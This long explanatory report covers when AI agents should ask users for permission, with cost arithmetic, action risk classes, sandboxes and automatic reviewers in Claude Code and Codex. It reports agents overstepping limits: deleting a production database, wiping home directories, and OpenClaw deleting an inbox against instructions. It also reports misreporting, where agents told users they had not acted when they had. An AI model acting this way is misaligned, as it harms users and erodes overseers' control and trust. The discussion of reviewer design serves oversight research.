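Even that small gain disappears if users sometimes refuse good transfers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people who had to approve every action refused about 6% of those the task required. At that rate, if each wrong refusal takes $5 worth of time to sort out, refusals add 30 cents to the average cost of asking. This brings the total to 63 cents, more than the inattentive user's check saves.

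The next table leaves out wrong refusals and shows the smallest loss, in dollars, that justifies asking a question that costs 33 cents. The middle column uses a catch rate close to the testers' overall rate.

| Chance the action is unwanted | User catches 50% | User catches 14% | User catches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33 | 119 | 333 |
| 0.5% | 133 | 476 | 1,333 |
| 0.1% | 667 | 2,381 | 6,667 |

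The table also helps when it is hard to put a dollar figure on a harm, because the designer only has to judge whether the loss exceeds a threshold. In the trip example, the agent must enter a passport number on a booking page. If there is a 0.5% chance that the page is fraudulent and the user catches half of such pages, asking is worthwhile for any loss above $133. A stolen passport number could plausibly cost more than that, so the agent should ask.

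When users catch few errors, asking them to confirm a risky action leaves most of the risk in place. If the agent makes the 2,000-dollar transfer without asking, the expected loss is 10 dollars. If it asks a user who catches 5% of errors, the expected cost is still about 9.83 dollars, including the 33 cents for asking. Leaving the transfer to the user costs 6.67 dollars if it takes them ten minutes, plus the cost of any mistakes they make. If the user catches half of all errors, asking is cheaper, at 5.33 dollars. Handing over a step, or forbidding it, therefore makes most sense when the possible loss is large and users are unlikely to notice a problem.

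As agents improve, $p$ falls. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model is significantly less likely than its predecessor to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in browsing and office tasks. If a new model halves the chance of an unwanted action, the smallest loss worth asking about doubles. But $p$ is hard to measure for rare accidents, and it changes with every new model. The possible loss from a payment or a deletion is easier to estimate in advance, which is probably why developers usually sort steps by their consequences.

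### What makes a mistake expensive

Most schemes start with whether the action can be undone and how much damage it could do. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes grading actions for Operator, an earlier browser agent, by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse that harm. In its example, the agent searches for shoes, goes to the checkout page and completes the purchase, and only the purchase needs a safeguard.

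In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) recommend the same two dimensions, which they call reversibility and impact. They warn that a very coarse classification blocks safe actions and a very fine one is hard to maintain.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. Restoring a file from the trash takes seconds, but rebuilding it from memory may take days. Some losses are permanent, such as a family photograph with no backup. The designer should count both the work of reversing an action and anything that would be lost for good.

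An action is usually harder to reverse when it affects other people. A user can delete a wrong entry from their own calendar, but they can't make the host forget an itinerary the host has already read. The host also had no chance to refuse. If $L$ includes only the user's losses, the agent will ask too rarely about actions that harm someone else.

Money is the easiest property to handle because the amount is known before the agent pays. A user could allow small purchases and require the agent to ask before making any purchase above a set limit. The user could also set a total budget so that many small payments don't add up to a large loss.

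Even reading can be risky when the data is sensitive. Yan's classification therefore labels what a tool does separately from the kind of data it handles, such as health, financial or location data. Reading a bank record is labeled both as a read and as access to financial data. A third label records whether the tool affects other people, money or the physical world.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how these properties combine. The company had Claude rate the risk of actions by customers' agents on a scale from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4, higher than deploying bug fixes to live web applications (3.6), even though retrieving a record changes nothing. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8, and automatically sending meeting reminders scored 1.7.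 These scores are Claude's judgements, not measured losses. Cryptocurrency trading scored only 2.2, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

Scope is how much a single action affects. Archiving one email by mistake is a nuisance, but archiving 5,000 could hide weeks of unanswered messages. An agent could ask for confirmation only when an action affects more than, say, 20 items, or work through a large set in small batches so that someone can stop it early.

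### Why the same command can be harmless or disastrous

Like the rebuild command described earlier, deleting all the temporary files in a folder is safe in some projects but not in others, as Wang and colleagues point out.

The harm a wrong step can do also depends on which systems the agent can access. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the incident to an overly broad configuration that let the agent write to production systems during a development task. Deleting a disposable test database might have taken only a few minutes to fix.

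Suppose there is a 1% chance that a deletion is unwanted, and the user would catch half of these mistakes if asked. If rebuilding the test database costs 5 dollars, asking saves less than 3 cents on average. If losing the production database costs 50,000 dollars, asking saves 250 dollars on average. A rule that treats all deletions alike would either waste the user's attention on the test database or leave the production database unprotected.

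More recently, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had, in a handful of cases, accidentally wiped the user's entire home directory while trying to redefine a temporary folder. This happened when users had given it full access and switched off the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and systems a program can reach. With a suitable sandbox, the mistake would have destroyed much less. A permission request might not have helped, because a command meant to set up a temporary folder looks routine.

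Sorting rules should therefore cover the setting as well as the action. For a deletion, the agent should know whether the system is live and whether a recent backup exists. For an email, it should know whether the recipients are colleagues or the public. If it can't find out, it should assume the case where a mistake would do more harm.

### Making a step safe enough not to ask about

Instead of asking about a risky step, a designer can often make the mistake cheaper. Undo does this if someone notices the mistake in time. Let $s$ be the probability that they do, $R$ the cost of reversing the action and $D$ the full loss if nobody reverses it. The expected loss from an unwanted action is then

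$$L = s \cdot R + (1-s) \cdot D$$

Suppose the flight in the trip example costs 400 dollars and is non-refundable. If there is a 1% chance that the ticket is wrong and the user catches half of such mistakes, asking before the payment saves 2 dollars on average, well above the 33 cents it costs to ask.

Now suppose the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours. Cancelling takes six minutes, worth 4 dollars, and the user has a 90% chance of spotting the wrong date in the confirmation email before the deadline. The expected loss from a wrong date falls from 400 dollars to about 44. Asking beforehand saves only 22 cents on average, so the agent can pay without asking.

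If the user notices the mistake in time in only half of cases, the expected loss is 202 dollars and asking saves about a dollar. A cancellation period is therefore a good substitute for a permission check only if someone looks at the result before the period ends. An agent that buys a ticket on Friday evening for someone who reads their email on Monday should ask first.

A draft has no effect until the user acts on it. The agent can write the email to the host and leave it unsent, so the user can correct any mistakes before it goes out. OpenAI suggests a similar arrangement for booking appointments at driving-licence offices in the United States, in which the agent finds an appointment and prepares the booking for the user to approve.

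Under the expected-loss rule, an agent seldom needs to ask before creating a draft, but users may still want to know what it does without asking. Michael and Roesner found that Claude created an email draft without asking, even though they had selected "Needs approval". Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. The draft was low-risk, but the setting had led them to expect a question.

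Trash folders do the same for deletions. An agent can move files to the trash freely and ask only before emptying it. This protects the user only if the trash keeps the files long enough and the agent can't empty it without asking.

An isolated copy protects the original from mistakes in many steps at once. A coding agent can edit and delete files in a copy of a project, and the user decides at the end whether to apply the changes to the original. Huang and Zhou describe several layers of containment, including restricted file and network access, rate limits and spending caps. They point out that Codex can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says that its automatic reviewer needs to check only a small share of actions, partly because sandboxing already covers many of them.

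Isolation also limits what the agent can do. An agent without network access can't book a flight, and one with access to only half the files may not find the cause of a bug. Huang and Zhou recommend the tightest restrictions that still let the agent finish its task.

None of these measures can take back information that has left the user's control. A traveller may be able to cancel a hotel booking, but can't withdraw a passport number given to a fraudulent site. Filling in a form without submitting it isn't necessarily safe either, because a website can record the details as the agent types them.

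In the trip example, the agent could choose a refundable hotel room and leave the email to the host as a draft. Then only entering the passport details and buying the non-refundable ticket would clearly need permission beforehand.

### How many real actions are irreversible

Irreversible actions seem to be rare in current use. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, or individual actions, by agents that customers had built with its models. It classified only 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only before such actions would ask about once every 125 steps, or two or three times in one of the 318-step professional tasks described earlier.

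The share may be higher in everyday tasks. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled calls, and programmers can usually reverse an edit. Long sequences of edits also add many reversible calls, which lowers the overall percentage. In the trip example, four of the twelve steps could be irreversible: entering the passport number, paying for the flight, paying for the hotel and emailing the host.

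The figure also depends on Claude judging each call in isolation. Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data because of privacy restrictions, and some of the actions may have been simulated. The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, so it may not represent current use.

Even an exact figure for irreversible steps would not determine how many permission checks a task needs. An email can't be unsent, but a mistake in it may be trivial, while a reversible change to a live website can lose customers until someone fixes it.

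Anthropic also estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, although a complex task may well include more steps that deserve a check. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as tasks get longer, which is a reason to choose in advance which steps to ask about.

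### How well software can sort actions

An agent may have access to hundreds of tools, and users often can't tell from their technical names what could go wrong. Yan tested whether a language model could label the consequences of using each tool. The collection contained 538 tools from 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. Yan chose 120 of the tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones, and three people labelled each independently.

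Claude Sonnet 5 labelled each tool from its name, description and list of inputs. Yan used 20 tools to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. Its labels matched the human consensus on the main action for 90% of those tools, and on the complete set of actions, including secondary ones, for 69%. Agreement was 78% on data sensitivity and 87% on effects outside the user's own environment.

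The model matched the complete set of action labels for 72.5% of all 120 tools. Among simpler methods, looking for words such as "delete" matched the complete set for 43.3%, and sorting tools into broad read, write and administrator permissions did so for 16.7%.

Yan then simulated a rule forbidding each category of action in turn. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and needlessly stopped 4% of the others. When it sent uncertain cases to the user instead, the share of forbidden tools that could run without review fell to 11%, but unnecessary questions rose to 7%. This helped little because the model was seldom uncertain, even when it was wrong. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

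Missed tools matter more when the system forbids an action than when it asks the user for permission. Forbidding stops 86% of the tools in the category. If the system asks instead, and users refuse 13.6% of dangerous requests as Anthropic's testers did, it stops only about 12% of dangerous actions. Perfect labels would raise that to 13.6%. The two rates come from unrelated tests, but they suggest that for permission requests, users' inattention is a bigger problem than sorting errors.

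False alarms could make that problem worse because consequential actions are rare. Suppose 8 of an agent's 1,000 steps are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, and the labels are as accurate as in Yan's simulation. The agent would ask for confirmation on 7 of the 8 irreversible steps and about 40 harmless ones, so about 85% of its questions would be unnecessary. The true share is probably lower because Yan chose difficult tools. And once a developer corrects a tool's wrong label, the agent stops asking needlessly about that tool.

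Yan's system has another limitation that better labels won't fix. It classifies tools by what they can do in general, regardless of the details of each use. A payment tool gets the same label for a $2 purchase and a $2,000 transfer, and a deletion tool gets the same label in a test folder and a live system. The designer therefore has to add rules about amounts, recipients and locations.

The labels also rely on the tool maker's description. A malicious maker could describe a harmful tool as harmless, and Yan didn't test that. Action labels varied between repeated runs for 5 of 10 difficult tools, but for none of 10 clear ones. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The method also labels each tool separately, so it can't detect harm that arises only when the agent combines several harmless steps.

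### What agent products always confirm

Makers avoid some of this uncertainty by listing actions that the agent must always ask about first. The next table compares three companies' browser agents. The ChatGPT entries draw on the cloud browser and app guides described earlier and on OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The Claude entries include a rule on financial sites from Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*.

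| Step | ChatGPT | Gemini in Chrome | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a payment | Asks | User may have to complete it | Prohibited |
| Creating an account | Asks | User may have to do it | Prohibited |
| Sending a message | Depends on the app's settings | Asks | Depends on the permission mode |
| Deleting something | Asks | Asks | Prohibited if permanent |
| Entering personal details | Asks | Asks before submitting a form | Asks; card and ID data prohibited |
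| Opening a banking site | Asks by default, as for any new site | Asks | Asks |

All three makers treat payments, new accounts and deletions as serious, but they disagree about how an agent should handle them. ChatGPT relies on the user to spot a wrong payment in the confirmation request. Claude avoids that weakness by leaving purchases to the user, which makes it less useful for booking a trip. The user would also have to enter the passport number, since Claude may not handle ID data.

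Some entries, such as Google's rule of asking about web forms and calendar events, are broader than the expected-loss rule would justify. Mistral AI's Work agent must also ask about accepting a calendar invitation. A private calendar entry is easy to delete, so asking about it uses up attention that the user may need later for a payment. But users can predict what a broad rule covers without knowing how the agent judges risk.

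OpenAI offers an intermediate setting for connected apps that approves low-risk actions automatically. An action may need further review if it can affect another service or expose sensitive information, or if it may be hard to undo. Examples include changing sharing or security settings. Such a change can matter more than a small purchase because it can expose many files at once.

Anthropic's rules are harder to reconcile. The Anthropic permissions guide says that Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information, whatever mode the user has chosen. But in the no-approvals mode, Claude never pauses to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically. A cautious user would not assume that Claude will ask for these permissions in that mode.

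A confirmation list also helps only if the agent recognises the actions on it. Google warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the predecessor of ChatGPT Work asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considered this an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The rate was higher for the most serious actions, at 100% for financial transactions and changes to document permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. ChatGPT Work's rates may differ.

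A fixed rule outside the model can make some confirmation requests more reliable. 9to5Google quotes Google as saying that Chrome checks a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking and medical records, before letting the agent visit one. For other consequential actions, Google says only that the agent "will try to pause". The fixed check works even if the model misjudges the risk, but it misses any site not on the list. Anthropic asks users to report sites missing from its own lists.

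## Who decides during the task whether to ask

Something has to decide whether a rule such as "ask before anything irreversible" applies to each step. That can be the agent itself, ordinary software that enforces fixed rules, or an automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks each action.

| Decider | What it sees | What it returns | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | As much of the task as fits in its working memory, including its own reasoning | An action or a question | Misjudges how likely it is to be wrong, or loses the instruction to ask |
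| Fixed rules | The kind of action and details such as a file path or web address | Allow, ask or forbid | Can't take account of what the user meant |
| Automatic reviewer | The user's messages and the agent's actions, and in some products their results | Allow or block, with a reason | Treats an earlier remark by the user as consent |

### The agent's own judgement

The agent usually has the most information about the task, so it is well placed to notice that a request has two possible meanings. But to decide when to ask, it has to estimate its own chance of being wrong and weigh the harm of a mistake against the time the user would spend answering. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models make that choice.

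They used a simpler form of the earlier rule for when to ask, which assumes that the person always decides correctly. If $c_w$ is the cost of acting on a wrong decision and $c_\ell$ the cost of handing it to a person, the model should hand it over when the probability $p$ that its own decision is right satisfies

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If a mistake is four times as bad as a handover, the model should act without asking only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. An overconfident model acts too often. For example, if it estimates an 80% chance of being right but is right only 70% of the time, it will go ahead even though acting is, on average, 1.2 times as bad as asking.

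The models had to predict real decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. For each case, the model was told, as a hint, how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or hand the decision over. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to find the level at which each model handed over half its decisions.

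Qwen3.5-9B usually acted without asking when a decision had more than a 56% chance of being right. For the larger Qwen3.5-397B, the threshold was 81%. In OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the larger GPT-5-mini had the lower threshold, 53% compared with 91% for GPT-5-nano. For a decision with an 80% chance of being right, GPT-5-nano would usually ask and GPT-5-mini would usually act. A designer who moves to a larger model from the same maker could therefore get far more questions or far fewer with the same instructions.

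Most of the models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on judging whether online comments were toxic.

Stating the costs helped if the model also reasoned before deciding. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as a handover. When the models also reasoned first, Qwen3.5-9B went from 62.0% correct choices to 78.8%, and GPT-5-mini from 64.7% to 87.1%. For Qwen3.5-9B, neither stating the costs nor reasoning made much difference alone.

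Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that calculated the expected cost worked better still. It then chose correctly almost every time, even on film preferences, which the training had left out. But it took its accuracy from the hint, and without the hint it made up a figure, usually too high, and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. An agent picking a flight gets no such hint, so it can learn the arithmetic from training and still estimate $p$ badly. The test covered only yes-or-no predictions with known costs, and the thresholds probably don't carry over to other models or tasks.

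*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of multi-step tasks in simulated environments. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

On average, the 17 models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back correctly in 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The models were no more careful when a task would change something, such as sending an email, than when it only asked for information. When the problem became apparent during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the warning sign had appeared in a tool's output.

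Some agents acted first and noticed the problem afterwards. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took the action and then told the user they had not, which leaves the user with no reason to check.

The failure rate somewhat overstates the danger, because in nearly 18% of the failed runs the agent did no harm and only failed to explain that it had stopped. Newer versions of the tested models have since been released, but better models don't automatically hold back more reliably. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved at this by 13 and 22 points, respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

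### An instruction is not an enforced stop

A user can tell an agent when to ask, but this works only if the agent retains the instruction during the task. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had the agent OpenClaw go through her email. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reports for Fortune that she had told it to confirm before acting, and that it began deleting her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

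According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of Yue's emails, although she had asked it only to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same instructions had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was too large for the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. OpenClaw compressed the earlier conversation to make room, and by Yue's account her instruction got lost. She wasn't sure this was the whole explanation, because she had earlier tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed one.

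Whatever the exact cause, nothing outside the model prevented the deletions. An enforced stop in the software that passes the agent's commands to the mail service would hold each delete command until Yue approved it. This would work even if the model no longer had any of the conversation in its context. Since she only wanted suggestions, she could also have given the agent permission to read mail but not delete it.

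Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote the instruction into its permanent memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that text in this file survives compression. The agent is therefore less likely to forget the instruction, but the model could still fail to follow it. According to readers the article cites, OpenClaw did have one enforced stop, triggered by a message containing only the word "stop". Yue's two messages telling the agent to stop were worded differently, and neither seems to have triggered it.

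### What fixed rules can and can't decide

A fixed rule produces the same decision regardless of how long the task is or how persuasive the agent's reasoning is. OpenAI uses such rules to control network access for its employees' coding agents. The rules allow connections to expected addresses, block some others, and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

A rule for when to ask can't account for what the user wanted. In an incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A rule could require approval for every deletion on the server, but it would then also interrupt a user who had named the exact branch to delete.

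Broad rules, such as the blanket permission for Python described earlier, cause the opposite problem. OpenAI's Auto-review documentation recommends narrow rules, such as one that allows only the command that runs a project's tests.

### How Claude Code's automatic reviewer works

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a reviewer. An action goes through these stages:

1. The software applies the fixed rules first. It lets the agent read and search files, and it follows the user's own rules, except that it sets aside any that would allow almost any code to run.
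2. The agent may edit files inside the project without a review, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most typed commands, web requests and actions in connected services.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, it returns a reason and tells the agent to look for a safer route, not a way around the block. The agent usually finds one or asks the user.
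5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, manual approval returns. If no user is present to ask, the run ends.

In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. The company removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. But the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job by number, the reviewer can't see whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. By August the reviewer also received some facts about the setting, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code was about to go to a public site.

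The review has two steps. A quick yes-or-no check errs on the side of blocking, and only the actions it flags get a slower check with reasoning. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two together blocked 0.4%. A wrong block usually makes the agent retry once and takes none of the user's time.

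Reviewers of this kind still miss some harmful actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user's request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic gives three examples of actions the reviewer stopped inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an employee wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A rule based only on the type of action might have allowed both, because publishing code and assigning roles are ordinary tasks, but the reviewer could compare each action with what the employee had asked for.

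This reviewer checks whether an action is permitted, not whether it is correct. Its default rules mainly cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted sources and affecting other people's work. If a user asked for a flight, a reviewer with similar rules could easily approve payment for a ticket on the wrong date.

### What the production data can show

Besides the tester study, Anthropic's main evidence is the comparison of flagged sessions mentioned earlier, in which 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious unintended harm, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, where a 7 is roughly as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The gap remained at every other severity level.

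Most sessions never get flagged, and Anthropic included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. The flagged sessions are therefore not a random sample, and the figures don't show that one in 16 of all manually approved sessions ends in serious harm.

The selection could also distort the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 session in 1,000 contains serious unintended harm in either mode, and that the safety systems flag every harmful session. If they flag 16 of every 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of the flagged sessions are harmful. If they flag 42 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts look suspicious, 2.4% are. The published gap would then appear even though both modes were equally safe. The true difference could also be larger than the published one. To find out, Anthropic would have to grade a random sample of sessions or assign the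 modes at random.

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company had tested the mode internally and with outside specialists, but its published figures cover only Claude Code. The results may not carry over to office work, because a message sent to a customer can't be taken back the way most code edits can.

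### OpenAI's version

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent in Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, and the reviewer examines only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. In an illustration based on use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay in the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies 7. After 4 of the denials, the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stops and asks the user.

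OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's did in March. It gets the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look things up without changing anything. Codex interrupts its work after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Requests to control an app on the user's computer still go directly to the user.

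### Does automatic review free users or shut them out?

Supporters of automatic review argue that it frees users to decide which folders and websites the agent may use. In OpenAI's illustration, manually approving all 720 requests would take the user 14 hours, at 70 seconds each including the interruption penalty used earlier. The three questions that remain under automatic review take less than four minutes. Automatic review also gives users less reason to switch off the prompts, as many do. Trębacz and colleagues prefer a separate reviewer because the main agent's job is to finish the task, so it may treat an approval as an obstacle.

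Some users do use the attention freed by fewer interruptions to set limits on the agent. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The article, which Anthropic published, draws on interviews with engineers at three companies. One engineer's colleagues forbid the most dangerous commands outright, another engineer set the reviewer never to approve messages to other people, and a third goes back to checking each action when working on live systems. These engineers are satisfied customers with technical skills, so their accounts show that this way of working is possible, not that it is typical.

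Michael and Roesner object that automatic review is opaque and gives users little control. When they tried Codex, they could switch its reviewer on or off only for a whole session, not for individual tools. The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting let through the email draft described earlier, and the only way to prevent this was to block the tool entirely. They argue that such settings only appear to give users control. They want products to disclose when a model is making the decision, and to rely more on fixed, predictable enforcement.

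The objection is weaker for the two coding agents than for the chatbot. Users can switch off auto mode in Claude Code, as Michael and Roesner note, and both companies let users read and adjust the reviewer's policy. But users can't tell from the policy how a model will apply it to a particular action. And people who use an agent for email or travel are less likely than programmers to look for the policy, so the objection becomes more serious as auto mode spreads to other apps.

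Fixed enforcement is not yet a complete replacement. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research systems and found that 12 use fixed enforcement, but none of those 12 has both precisely defined rules and little effort for the user.

A designer can use more than one decider. In the trip example, software can hold the passport details, the two payments and the email to the host until the user approves, because the designer can list those steps in advance. The agent can ask when the invitation gives two possible addresses for the meeting. The reviewer can decide whether to ask about actions that nobody planned for, such as installing a hotel's app because its website has stopped working.

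## Grouping harmless steps and asking once

The software in the trip example holds four steps for approval. A designer can cut the requests to one or two by letting the harmless steps run without asking and combining the rest.

### Four ways to replace many requests

With plan approval, the user accepts or edits the agent's list of steps before the work starts. If the agent has misunderstood the task, the user can correct it before any work has to be redone. But the agent hasn't searched for anything yet, so a user who approves the line "pay for the flight" doesn't know which flight it will be or what it will cost.

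A scoped permission lets the agent act freely within stated limits, such as a folder, a sum of money or a period of time. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one version in the Microsoft browser agent mentioned earlier. The user lists the websites the agent may visit, and the agent must ask before visiting any others. Some products also let the user grant permission for a whole session. Without further limits, this covers everything the agent does until the session ends, including actions the user did not anticipate.

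A standing rule applies across tasks. For example, the user might always allow calendar lookups and never allow the agent to share a passport number. Only "allow" and "never" rules reduce the number of requests, because an "ask" rule makes the agent check with the user before every action of that kind.

Staging reorders the work so that the agent first does everything that is easy to undo and prepares the rest, for example by writing an email without sending it. It then asks once, just before the actions with lasting effects. The user can see the actual flight and email, and so can check the work and give permission in response to a single request. The drawback is that an early mistake may have spoiled a lot of preparation by then.

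### The trip with two requests

The next table shows the twelve steps arranged in stages, with an early check on the dates and budget and one request for confirmation before the lasting actions.

| Step | Reversible? | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invitation | Yes | Nothing to undo |
| 2. Check the calendar | Yes | Nothing to undo |
| 3. Choose the travel dates | Yes | Choose again |
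| *Early check: dates and budget* | | |
| 4. Search for flights | Yes | Nothing to undo |
| 5. Select a flight | Yes | Select another |
| 6. Search for hotels | Yes | Nothing to undo |
| 7. Select a hotel | Yes | Select another |
| *Request: book, pay and send* | | |
| 8. Enter the traveller's details | No | The site has the passport number |
| 9. Pay for the flight | No | The ticket is non-refundable |
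| 10. Pay for the hotel | Perhaps | Depends on the cancellation terms |
| 11. Put the trip in the calendar | Yes | Delete the entry |
| 12. Email the itinerary | No | The host has read it |

Before the second stop, the agent drafts the email so that the user can approve its text along with the bookings. The request then covers steps 8 to 12. It lists the two booking sites and gives a maximum price for both the flight and the hotel, because an airline may add charges after the agent has entered the traveller's details.

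The order of the payments matters too. If the hotel allows free cancellation, the agent should book it (step 10) before the flight (step 9). If the flight then sells out, the agent can cancel the room. In the original order, a full hotel could leave the user with a non-refundable ticket and nowhere to stay.

The next table compares this schedule with the two extremes, using the earlier image-editing timings (10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one). It assumes the user notices a wrong date at the first opportunity.

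| Schedule | Planned requests | No mistake | Wrong date in step 3 | Lasting harm from the wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every step is final | 12 | 120 s | 143 s | None |
| Early check and one staged request | 2 | 20 s | 49 s | None |
| One check after step 12 | 1 | 10 s | 129 s | A wasted ticket, a hotel to cancel and a misinformed host |

If each request also adds a 60-second interruption for the user, the twelve requests take 14 minutes on a run without mistakes, and the two requests take 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

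When nothing goes wrong, the single check at the end saves 10 seconds over the staged schedule, worth about 11 cents at the earlier rate of $40 an hour. But if there is a 2% chance of a wrong date on a $400 ticket, checking too late loses an average of $8 on the ticket alone.

The early check is hard to justify on time alone in a task this short. Without it, the user would still see the wrong date in the request before step 8, but the agent would have to repeat five steps instead of one, which takes 40 seconds longer. A 10-second check therefore saves time on average only if the dates or budget are wrong more than a quarter of the time.

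The better argument for the early check is that the user may overlook the date in the longer request. If the date has a 2% chance of being wrong and the user would miss half of those mistakes in the longer request, the average loss is 4 dollars. An early check that catches half of the mistakes the user would otherwise miss saves 2 dollars on average.

With a more reliable agent that has a 0.2% chance of choosing a wrong date, the early check saves only 20 cents. That still justifies taking 10 seconds of the user's time, but not if the check also interrupts them, which would bring the total cost to 78 cents. The agent should then ask only if the user is still at the screen, as they probably will be, since step 3 comes about half a minute after they hand over the task.

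### Why people reject plans more often than single requests

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, since plans come up rarely and while the user is still thinking about the task.

The content of plans could also explain the gap. If each step in a plan had the same 3% chance of an objection as a single request, and the objections were independent, users would reject a plan of 16 steps about 39% of the time:

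$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$$

That figure could arise without any extra attention. Plans also contain more to disagree about. A programmer may reject one because they prefer a different approach, but a request to run a test gives them little to have a preference about. Anthropic's article doesn't give reasons for the rejections, so attention and content may both contribute. The figures also don't show whether people notice a dangerous step inside a plan. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in single requests but doesn't report doing the same with plans.

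### People often trust a flawed plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's plans. Its 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan and turned each main step into one action. One group could edit the plan, another could correct the actions as the agent proposed them, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Three of the six plans contained a flaw.

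On average, the agent reached the correct result in 54% of tasks when people had no say, 53% when they supervised the actions, 47% when they edited the plan and 56% when they did both. The overall differences were not statistically significant, but involvement improved results in some tasks and worsened them in others.

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The agent's plan put both transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did.

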